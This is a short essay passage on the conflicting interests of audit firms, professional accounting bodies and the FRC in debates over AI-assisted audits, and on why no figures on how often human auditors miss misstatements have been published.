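Audit firms sell both AI-assisted audits and the services of qualified people, and they tend to speak in favour of both. Ingham (2026) reports that KPMG's Cath Burnet said AI agents "absolutely will help us with audit quality" and that AI will never run an audit. Both statements may be true, but they also suit a firm that wants clients to pay for new technology without questioning the number of auditors they still need.

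Professional bodies represent the people AI might replace. A rule that a qualified accountant must review every significant output would protect readers if the reviews work, and members' jobs either way. Fedyk and colleagues found a fall in junior staff, which gives the bodies a concrete reason to worry. But they don't always argue for their members' narrow interest. ACCA and CA ANZ, for example, wanted auditors to consider the risk of not using technology. The FRC also has mixed aims, since its guidance supports AI partly to promote economic growth.

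None of these interests makes an argument wrong, but they may help explain why nobody has published the share of misstatements that human auditors miss. A firm that found a high share would help anyone suing it over a failed audit, and a professional body that found one would undermine its own members. Investors would gain most from the comparison, but they can't run the test because they don't have access to the audit files.
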